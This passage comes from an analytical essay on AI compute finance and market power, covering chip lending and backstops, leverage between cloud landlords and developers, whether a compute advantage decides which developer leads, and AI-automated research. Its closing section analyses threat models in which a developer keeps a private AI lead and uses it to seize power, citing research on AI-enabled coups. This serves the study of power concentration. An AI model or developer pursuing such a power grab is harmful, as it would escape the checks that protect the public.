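Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes (promises to pay later) in place of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement carry 13%. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and settled five years later, it would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. Anthropic told investors that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*).

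Broadcom's support for Anthropic is less secure than Google's because Broadcom depends more on Anthropic for revenue. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Adding it Up* that Anthropic's yearly commitments to Broadcom equal about 39% of Broadcom's revenue, while its commitments to Alphabet equal about 4% of Alphabet's. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose one of its main customers just as lenders called on its backstops, and it might also be left with unpaid notes. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the guarantor is weakest when it has to pay. According to EconoTimes, the Fed has warned more generally that large technology companies may have to absorb the losses of weaker ones, so their exposure could be greater than their balance sheets show.

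Nvidia wants to do something similar for many more borrowers. It has announced financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR that aim to raise over $500 billion from outside investors for data centres that use its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that many AI companies have demand for compute but cannot yet get finance at the scale or cost they need. Nvidia's backing will cover up to 25% of a financing, based on the chips' residual value. Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business* describes this as a disguised price cut. Nvidia keeps its prices and profit margins but makes its chips cheaper to finance, at a time when Google can offer TPUs backed by its own cash.

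If the platforms raised the full $500 billion and Nvidia supported a quarter of it, Nvidia would be exposed to losses on $125 billion. Nvidia is asking outside investors to bear a much larger share of the risk than they do in the first Anthropic vehicle, where Broadcom supports 87% of the debt. The $500 billion is still a target, and investors may not accept those terms for developers weaker than Anthropic.

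Nvidia already supports neoclouds in other ways. It has promised to buy $6.3 billion of cloud services from CoreWeave through 2032 if other customers don't, in effect renting back its own chips. It also guaranteed up to $860 million of Nscale's rent at a site in Texas, and it owns shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale.

In these arrangements, the same company can be a developer's investor, supplier and competitor. The table is based on Rijo (2026), *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*.

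| Company | Invests in Anthropic | Supplies compute | Sells Claude to its own customers | Has competing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alphabet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Through cloud companies | No | No frontier rival |

As Barr noted, such circular finance returns investors' money to them as payment for chips and compute, so demand can look stronger than it is. Anthropic's contracts give some idea of the possible scale. Under a March 2026 agreement, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and may provide another $20 billion (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, according to the amended prospectus, as cited in Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The full $30 billion from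 Google could cover about a quarter of that spending. Amazon's April agreement, worth up to $20 billion, could cover 18% of the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised it.

The rest has to come from customers or other investors. In the third quarter of 2026, customers paid Anthropic $17.0 billion and compute cost it $9.9 billion, so its business doesn't currently depend on circular payments. Future payments are less certain. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud companies, but in June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

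### When a tenant depends on its landlord

A developer that rents compute always needs some landlord, but it doesn't necessarily depend on any particular one. Here, a tenant depends on a landlord if a split would hurt the tenant more than the landlord. Suppose the rent is m dollars a month and the tenant earns r dollars of revenue for each dollar it spends on compute. It takes T months to replace the chips, and the landlord takes U months to find another tenant. Ignoring other costs, a split costs each side

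tenant's loss = m × (r − 1) × T

landlord's loss = m × U

The tenant therefore loses more if

T ÷ U > 1 ÷ (r − 1)

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute. At that rate, an interruption to the compute it rents from SpaceX, for which it is due to pay $3.1 billion a month, would cost Anthropic about $2.2 billion a month and SpaceX $3.1 billion. Anthropic would lose more than SpaceX only if it took more than about 1.4 times as long to recover. That could happen in a shortage, when SpaceX might find a new tenant within weeks while Anthropic might have to wait many months for as many chips. In a glut, SpaceX might have the longer wait.

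The formula assumes that revenue falls in line with compute, which probably understates the harm to the tenant. Customers who find the service overloaded may leave for good, and a developer whose research is delayed could lose its lead. But the formula shows why a landlord's hold depends on the market as well as the contract.

### What an owner can do to a tenant

An owner has the most power over price when a contract is up for renewal or the tenant needs more capacity than it has reserved. Long contracts protect the tenant between renewals, but only for the capacity they cover. Anthropic expects to pay $125–150 billion for further TPU capacity delivered between 2028 and 2031, and Zinner reports that the final sum depends partly on pricing.

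Cloud owners can also charge for access to customers. When a business buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon collects a fee for the infrastructure and a share of the revenue. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) estimates Amazon's operating margin on Bedrock at about 55% in the first quarter of 2026, well above what it would earn by only renting out the chips. Anthropic pays cloud fees on nearly half of its sales. In exchange, it reaches Amazon's customers and gets compute without a costly multi-year contract. The fees therefore pay for a real service, though only a few companies can sell it.

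In a shortage, an owner of compute can serve itself first. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). So far, Google seems to have done nearly the opposite. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was renting outside capacity at high short-term cost to support very large cloud customers, and Stratechery thinks he almost certainly meant Anthropic. Google's own researchers reportedly lacked compute, and SemiAnalysis blamed poor allocation of compute for part of DeepMind's difficulties. SemiAnalysis expects Google to sell more than 20% of its TPU shipments directly to Anthropic between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027.

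Google's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, said that Google earns money from each part of its technology separately and that he does not see the business as zero-sum. A compute owner with that view will supply its rivals for as long as they pay well, but this is a commercial decision that Google's management could change when the contracts expire.

Ending the contract is a more direct threat, though owners can rarely do so at short notice. From 2027, SpaceX can withdraw its chips on 90 days' notice. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much harder for Anthropic to leave. Except for some undelivered capacity at Microsoft, it can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

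If Anthropic ran out of money, the backstops could also let Broadcom take over the lease on the chips. If Fluidstack then stopped paying its landlords, Google, which competes with Anthropic, could end up with the leases on the buildings. The two suppliers would then decide who used more than a gigawatt of compute. Neither has that control as long as Anthropic pays its rent.

Software can tie a developer to one kind of chip. A developer that has tuned its programs for TPUs has to rework them for Nvidia's chips, and it can get TPUs only through Google and its partners. Anthropic has spent years on software that lets it use Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips as a single pool. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that moving a finished model to Amazon's Trainium takes longer than moving it to Nvidia hardware, but typically only days. Anthropic's main difficulty in changing suppliers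 is therefore finding enough free chips. A smaller developer that has written software for only one kind of chip might find reworking it just as hard as finding chips.

Anthropic has given the suppliers that invest in it little voting power, which limits how much they can influence it as shareholders. They mainly hold Class N stock, which has no vote except where the law requires one, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Once the company goes public, its founders will control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can appoint most of the directors. Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, though each can waive its own cap.

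The financing contracts give suppliers more influence than the shares do. Amazon will release its additional $15 billion in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity under their commercial agreements. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to keep growing on Amazon's chips, even if another supplier offers slightly better ones. Google can defer part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets.

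A large stake in a developer also gives the compute owner a reason to treat it well. Amazon values its investment in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, while Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year. If Amazon withheld compute and Anthropic lost a tenth of its value, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on paper. The stake therefore protects Anthropic, but it may also make Amazon less eager to compete against Anthropic.

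Finally, an owner can see from a developer's orders when the developer is expanding and what kinds of hardware it wants. A cloud company that sells the developer's models also sees some of the demand for them. Anthropic told investors that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its business that could inform their own strategies. The model itself is better protected. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe arrangements in which the cloud company runs a model with little or, ideally, no access to its weights, the numbers that training produces.

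### The FTC's 2025 report and what has changed

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a study of three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained equity, shares of revenue, and some rights to be consulted, to exercise control, or to limit the developer's dealings with others. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services.

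The staff warned in the study that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and skilled engineers, raise the cost of switching suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. They did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

Exclusivity has weakened since then. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead. It gave up that right in October 2025. By May 2026, Amazon was selling OpenAI's models and Microsoft was selling Anthropic's. Anthropic has added Microsoft, SpaceX and several neoclouds to its suppliers.

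The staff's concern about switching costs looks at least as serious as it did. Anthropic can buy compute from other companies, but it now owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276 billion regardless of use, in contracts that run as late as 2036. The information problem also remains, and more companies can observe each developer's plans because more now supply it.

### What tenants can do in return

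A developer can protect itself by renting from several owners. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* said this gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller lab, but added that contracted capacity is not the same as capacity that is powered and running. The number of suppliers can also overstate the protection. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, more than the average monthly payment under any other contract it has named, so the supplier with the shortest notice period will also be one of the hardest to replace.

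A developer can also protect itself by controlling the chips. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, Anthropic leases chips for its own use, and partners find the sites, secure the power and run the buildings. No cloud company can then reassign the chips to its own lab while Anthropic keeps paying. But Anthropic still depends on Google's chip design and on Broadcom, its supplier, lender and guarantor. It would be relying on Broadcom, which doesn't compete with it, in place of several cloud companies that do.

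Developers that try to build their own data centers can also fail. Poolside, an AI model developer, planned a 2-gigawatt campus in Texas with CoreWeave as the main tenant. CoreWeave withdrew after Poolside missed the deadline to bring the first cluster of chips online.

A tenant gains leverage if the landlord needs its money. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's revenue.

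| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale | About 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

Losing Anthropic's rent would seriously hurt Nscale but barely affect Microsoft or Amazon. So a developer has the least commercial leverage over the companies that own the most compute. OpenAI may be an exception. Its future payments to Microsoft amounted to 2.5 times the annual revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Microsoft would find it hard to replace a customer of that size.

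Even a very large customer usually cannot threaten to leave a fixed contract. Its leverage comes from being able to give its next order to a competitor, and from the risk that it can't pay. An owner expecting $100 billion in future rent might rather renegotiate with a struggling developer than take back chips that have lost most of their value.

### Has an owner refused compute to a rival?

Clear, documented cases of an owner refusing computing power to a developer are hard to find. The closest known case involves Microsoft and OpenAI, which were partners but increasingly also competitors. In October 2024, The New York Times reported that OpenAI employees were complaining that Microsoft provided too little computing power. OpenAI's contract had limited its freedom to buy elsewhere, though Microsoft had let it use some of Oracle's capacity that summer. The complaints do not show that Microsoft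 was trying to hold OpenAI back. Microsoft may simply have been unwilling to pay for data centres as fast as OpenAI wanted them, and it later let OpenAI look for other suppliers.

Refusals would be hard to detect, because an owner can usually turn a developer away without saying no, by offering a late delivery date or a price that only a desperate customer would pay. In 2026 many owners offered such terms for ordinary commercial reasons. A developer that still needs the owner's chips also gains little by complaining publicly. The lack of documented cases is therefore better evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI, whose supply contracts and compute use receive close attention, than about small developers, which an owner could turn away without anyone noticing.

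## Whether more compute makes a developer lead

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, yet for most of 2026 their models were ahead of those from Google and Meta, which own far more chips. This seems to count against premise 3, the claim that the large owners' ability to build early shapes which developers lead. How much it counts depends on whether the premise is read weakly, as claiming only that a leader needs some minimum amount of compute, or strongly, as claiming that the developer with access to the most compute wins. A leading developer here means one whose models are among the most capable publicly available, because outsiders can rarely compare unreleased models.

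### What extra compute buys

When a developer trains a model with more compute, the model's errors in predicting text shrink in a regular way. A simple version of this scaling law is

error = E + k × C^(−b)

where C is the training compute, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and k and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. A plausible value of b for language models is 0.15. Tripling the compute then cuts the removable error by 15%, and multiplying it by ten cuts it by 29%. The next tenfold increase costs ten times as much and removes only another 21% of the original error. A small drop in error can still make a large difference to what a model can do, so the law doesn't tell a developer how much its customers will notice.

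Better methods can substitute for more chips. A developer that finds a way to train equally good models with half the compute has, in effect, doubled its supply of chips. Researchers multiply physical compute by the efficiency of the methods and call the product effective compute. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could automate the economy, treats effective compute as the main driver of AI progress. The paper acknowledges that the measure doesn't account for the quality of the training data or for the possibility that a method works better at one scale than at another.

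Developers find better methods mostly by experiment, which also takes chips, so a developer with more chips can both train a larger model and test more ideas for the next one. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. That fits the idea that discoveries need compute, although they also employed many of the field's best researchers.

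Compute also brings in revenue that developers can spend on more compute. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*, OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, while its revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt each year. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, believes OpenAI would have grown faster with more chips. The figures can't prove this, because revenue also pays for chips. If each increases the other, they form a feedback loop, which OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* calls a "compounding advantage". Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing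 at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

This loop helps a developer that has customers, whoever owns the chips, but a developer with too few chips can lose some of the benefit. The newsletter essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) reports that Anthropic's service failed often in the spring of 2026, and that at least three attempts to free up capacity accidentally made its coding tool, Claude Code, worse. One of these faults lasted more than a month.

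### How large the advantage has to be

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, suggested in 2025 that a 100-fold advantage in compute is crucial, a tenfold one matters about as much as technical skill, and a threefold one doesn't matter. This rule of thumb rests on judgement rather than measurement, but it fits the scaling law fairly well. It also has some support from inside the industry. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites an interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown for the view that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the compute would probably make less progress than today's companies.

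A compute advantage can also be expressed as time. If every developer's fleet grows by a factor of g each year, one with k times less compute than the leader will reach the leader's present level after

years behind = ln k ÷ ln g

With fleets growing fourfold a year, a threefold gap in compute puts the follower about nine and a half months behind, a tenfold gap 20 months and a 100-fold gap 40 months. The real delay should be shorter, because the follower can use better methods discovered in the meantime.

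The same growth keeps raising the minimum compute a developer needs to compete. A developer that has a third of the leader's compute and stops expanding for a year will end up with a twelfth of the leader's compute. So the weak form of the claim implies that a developer has to keep adding compute to stay competitive, and only a few can afford to. By the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts counted only five companies able to spend the billions of dollars that a cutting-edge model costs.

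Those five had very similar amounts of compute by Nesov's standard. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, probably the largest user at the end of 2025, had about 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI, the smallest. If threefold differences don't matter, compute should not have determined how the five ranked, and we can't tell from their record in 2026 what a tenfold gap would have done.

### The record up to December 2026

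Meta is the usual example of a company that has many chips but no lead. Second Thoughts attributed this to dysfunction and repeated changes of leadership, and saw no obvious reason to believe that Meta would ever produce a cutting-edge general model. But for a long time Meta's researchers had much less compute than the company owned. According to Epoch AI, outside estimates in mid-2025 were that about half of Meta's chips ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Meta shifted heavily towards frontier models only late that year, when it promised its new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". By the summer of 2026 its Muse Spark 1.1 was competitive for its price, though not with the best models. That is quick progress for such a new lab, and it suggests that Second Thoughts was too pessimistic about Meta in the spring.

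SpaceXAI (then xAI) is a weaker counterexample than its enormous data centres suggest, because it still had the least compute of the five after building the two Colossus sites in record time. It did have spare chips, however, and key staff kept leaving. A newer model, Grok 4.5, brought it closer to the leaders that summer, but it did not catch them. According to International Business Times UK, Elon Musk said in November 2026 that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

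Google is the best test of the strong form of the claim, because it owned a quarter of the world's AI compute, yet in mid-2026 it seemed to be far behind the leading developers. Fewer than 1% of respondents to an informal survey cited by Second Thoughts preferred Gemini for coding, though the sample may have leaned towards Anthropic. That summer Demis Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chairman, and Jeff Dean, who had helped lead work on Gemini, left. Stratechery reported that SemiAnalysis then declared DeepMind no longer a frontier lab and said its odds of matching the best models again had "dropped to zero".

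That verdict now looks wrong. By December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 was among the strongest public models, along with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google had a bad year partly because DeepMind has to share Google's computing fleet. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to the cloud division, according to Epoch AI, though that half includes some business use of Gemini. Strategy also mattered. In Stratechery's view, Hassabis cared more about models that represent the physical world than about text and code, and code turned out to be what made money. Google's recovery shows the value of being able to pay for another attempt, though it doesn't prove that Google's chips rescued the company. A start-up that had fallen as far behind as Google seemed to be in July might have had trouble raising money for its next model, whereas Google could fund one from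 search advertising.

Anthropic and OpenAI provide the clearest evidence against the strong form. Second Thoughts describes a near-consensus among insiders that Anthropic, with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, had pulled ahead by late 2025 in the areas that mattered most. OpenAI roughly caught up in the spring with GPT-5.5. The essay attributes the rise of both companies to a loop in which early success attracts investors, customers and talented staff, who then help produce more success. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI had contracted for twice as much future capacity as Anthropic, but Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, faster than OpenAI's. If OpenAI's extra capacity arrives and the two companies remain level, the strong form will look even weaker.

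The three developers with the most compute at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also had the strongest public models a year later. This is weak evidence that compute helps a developer lead. Picking three of the five developers at random would give the right three one time in ten, and Epoch AI's estimated ranges for Anthropic's and Meta's compute overlap widely, so Meta may have had more than Anthropic. Good models also attract the money that buys chips. Ranking firms by the compute they own would have predicted the leaders less well, because it would have put Meta, Microsoft and Amazon above OpenAI and Anthropic. If compute does help a developer lead, the amount its researchers can use seems to matter more than the amount it owns.

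So the weak form of premise 3 holds, but the strong form fails for differences in compute as small as those among the five. Large balance sheets shaped the field mainly by determining which developers could stay in it. Some developers relied on a parent company's balance sheet, and others, such as Anthropic, relied on their suppliers' credit.

### How far behind the open models are

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones tests the claim over a wider range of compute, because the best open models come from Chinese developers, which have far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. The average difference in score was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Second Thoughts estimates that Chinese models lag by closer to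 eight months, because they tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work.

If fleets grow fourfold a year and compute alone determined quality, a developer four months behind the leader would have 1.6 times less compute, and one eight months behind would have 2.5 times less. The true gap in compute is probably much larger. Excluding smuggled chips, all Chinese companies together owned less compute at the end of 2025 than Anthropic alone was using, and many developers had to share it. Any one of them would have to rent a great deal of compute abroad to come within a factor of two of OpenAI.

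The followers do better than expected from their compute because they can copy the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that a developer that adopts a rival's methods avoids most of the cost of finding them. According to Second Thoughts, Chinese developers also use American models to generate training data and concentrate on tasks where American models have already succeeded. If the leaders slowed down, the followers might too.

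Following therefore takes much less compute than leading. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient in frontier models, but it does so while arguing that the United States should protect its lead over China, and it would benefit if Chinese competitors had fewer chips. The open models suggest that a large compute advantage gives a developer a lead of several months, at least while competitors can learn the leader's methods. In this industry, being several months behind can make a product hard to sell. Whether that lead would give anyone power over others depends on what the leader could do in those months.

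### When AI does the research

Until 2026, developers used compute to run experiments, while people supplied the ideas and the code. That year, they also began using it to run AI agents that do researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work in its research organisation for every workday of human labour. By November the figure was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, the figure was over $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time.

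This could make a given advantage in chips much more valuable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If two developers have equally good human researchers but one has k times as many chips, that developer's software progress is faster by a factor of k^0.45. If AI does all the labour instead, and the developers' models are equally good, the one with k times as many chips also has k times as much labour, so its progress is faster by a factor of k.

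| Advantage in compute | Faster progress if people do the research | Faster progress if AI does it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 times | 3 times |
| 10 times | 2.8 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 7.9 times | 100 times |

On this model, a threefold advantage after full automation would matter about as much as a tenfold advantage did before it. Nesov's rule that threefold differences don't matter might then stop being true, and the five developers differ by roughly that much.

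In practice, the frontier developers fall between the two columns. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from under 1% in February 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. The developers' models also differ in quality. In the spring, only Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos, the company's best model, for general work. A weaker model produces less research per chip, so an owner with a huge fleet and a mediocre model could still fall behind.

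METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has produced some evidence of how much AI speeds up research overall. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. The estimated rate of improvement ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning.

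Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling overall progress requires much more than twice the labour. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods. If methods supply between half and two-thirds of it, they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this range to 2–3 times to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4–9 times. Since the easiest discoveries are made first, Cotra thinks the figure may be about 10 by now. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

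Tadepalli objects that compute probably didn't stay on its old path. If AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Counting those chips lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. In a rough calculation where labour and R&D compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain under Greenblatt's exponents, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. On this account, a good part of the apparent self-improvement by AI comes from a developer buying more compute.

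### Whether experiments remain the bottleneck

A developer might soon have the equivalent of a million good researchers and still have to wait for its experiments to finish. People who study automated research disagree about how much this would hold it back. Much of the disagreement comes down to one parameter, ρ, in a formula that economists use for combining two inputs:

research output = [½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ)

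When ρ is close to zero, each input can substitute for the other fairly well, and the formula approaches the equal-weight model that Cotra uses. When ρ is negative, as with the value of −0.4 that often appears in the debate, each input becomes less useful without more of the other. At the extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input, partly because this is plausible and partly to keep the mathematics simple. In the table, experiment compute stays fixed while labour increases.

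| Labour | Output if ρ is near 0 | Output if ρ = −0.4 | Output if only compute counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.4 times | No change |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.9 times | No change |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.7 times | No change |

The first two columns are close at tenfold labour, which is about where Cotra puts Anthropic, so we can't easily tell from the present acceleration which is right. Later on, one allows explosive progress, while the other levels off at less than six times the old pace.

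Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, has examined the bottleneck objection in detail and doubts that it would stop an acceleration early on. Estimates of ρ come largely from ordinary industries, where nobody has had a hundred times more labour to use. Very capable AI researchers could choose better experiments, stop the hopeless ones early and write code that gets more out of each chip. Also, if ρ were well below zero, compute's share of developers' budgets should have shrunk as chips got cheaper, but it has not.

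Those who expect a bottleneck can reply that useful experiments now need more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four to five times a year, about as fast as OpenAI's whole fleet has been growing. If a developer has to test ideas at nearly full scale and its fleet grows at that rate, it can run no more of these tests than it could a year ago, however much cheaper each calculation has become.

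The dispute thus depends on whether an idea that works in a small model also works in a large one, which Josephson identifies as a key crux in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. If small tests are reliable, automated researchers could run enormous numbers of them on the chips they already have, but if the most important advances show up only at great scale, they will have to wait for compute to run larger tests.

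OpenAI's records partly support the second view. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra models to more secure environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra in the training and experiments it tracked fell by 59%, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other work waiting for those chips, though it may have been less valuable. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Anthropic's compute is growing quickly, so that finding is weak evidence about a developer whose fleet has stopped growing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute.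 Regular figures of this kind from several developers would help settle the question.

The answer matters less for premise 3, because with or without a bottleneck, compute becomes more important to who leads than it was when people did the research. A severe bottleneck would slow every developer down, but it would make chips the main difference between them. For example, if ρ is −0.4 and a developer already has 100 times its original labour, doubling its labour again raises output by 9%, while doubling its experiment compute raises output by 80%. If there is no bottleneck, automated labour can do the work, and that labour also runs on chips.

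A developer with a head start could still stay ahead of a rival with more chips if progress became fast enough. Suppose better methods double effective compute every two months. A developer four months ahead then has methods four times as efficient, which more than makes up for having a third of the chips. Its better-supplied rival would improve faster and might overtake it later, unless the leader used its position to get more chips first. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as expecting that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" once models help to build their successors.

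### Would an owner take its chips back?

An owner that rents chips to a developer gives up the research its own lab could have done with them, and this loss grows as AI takes over more of that research. But a developer with a better model than the owner's can also do more with the chips, so it can afford to pay more. If a year's use of a gigawatt of chips were worth $60 billion to Anthropic and $40 billion to the owner's lab, any rent between those figures would leave both better off, and the owner would have no reason to end the lease.

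The bargain fails if the owner would lose too much from the tenant's progress. If Anthropic's progress with that gigawatt would also cost the owner's lab $30 billion in lost customers and position, the owner needs at least $70 billion in rent, which is more than the chips are worth to Anthropic. A stake in the tenant, like Amazon's in Anthropic, offsets some of that loss. The bargain also fails if the owner's model catches up and its lab can use the chips as well as Anthropic can.

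SpaceX may soon have to choose between renting chips to Anthropic and using them itself. In November 2026, Musk predicted that Grok 5 would pass Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK. If he is right, SpaceX will have a better use for the chips just as it becomes free to give Anthropic notice, early in 2027. But it may be able to do both. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX was aiming to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100e, more than twice what its lab used at the end of 2025, and the rent would help pay for that.

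Google has so far favored its cloud customers over DeepMind when allocating chips. SemiAnalysis concluded in the summer that Google's cloud division had won the internal fight with DeepMind over them. Gemini 4 gives DeepMind a stronger claim to chips in the next round of allocation. Google can't easily take back the chips it has already promised to Anthropic, but it could decline to promise more. When leading fleets quadruple every year, a developer that starts level with its rivals and keeps all its chips but gets no new ones will have a quarter of their compute after twelve months.

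## How concentrated compute could become concentrated power

A lead in AI, or control over who gets compute, can make a company rich. Premise 4 is the stronger claim that either one lets its holder prevail over people who resist. Researchers have described many ways this could happen, most of which follow one of four routes. A developer could keep a large lead to itself, or someone could command a vast AI workforce. Whoever controls compute could decide who else may have AI, or a few companies could become so rich that governments depend more on them than on citizens. None of this has happened, and most of it would require AI more capable than today's.

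### A large lead kept private

This argument has four steps.

1. One developer gets far ahead of all the others.
2. It keeps its best systems for its own use.
3. Those systems outclass everyone else's at something that matters for power, such as hacking, weapons research or political strategy.
4. The people in charge use the advantage before others catch up or intervene.

Step 2 is already partly true. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a developer's own staff are the first to use each new system. Anthropic's engineers, for example, were the first to use Mythos. Stix and colleagues think developers may release less over time, because a system that speeds up research can be worth more to a company when used internally than when sold. They worry that a developer could gain a great deal of power this way without anyone outside noticing.

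Secrecy can also have a good motive. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) predicts that developers will withhold the most powerful capabilities, such as advanced hacking, for safety reasons. Outsiders could therefore go months without being able to tell a cautious developer from a power-hungry one.

Those months would matter more if AI sped up research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months of AI taking over all the research, if no new bottleneck appeared. At that pace, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate. Rivals would still reach the same point four months later, so this large advantage would be brief.

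The move from step 3 to step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Four months is a short time to turn capable software into control of a country, especially when the people who could stop the attempt have slightly older systems of their own. A modest lead would also leave existing checks in place. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, write that these checks work only while no actor can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

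### Command of an AI workforce

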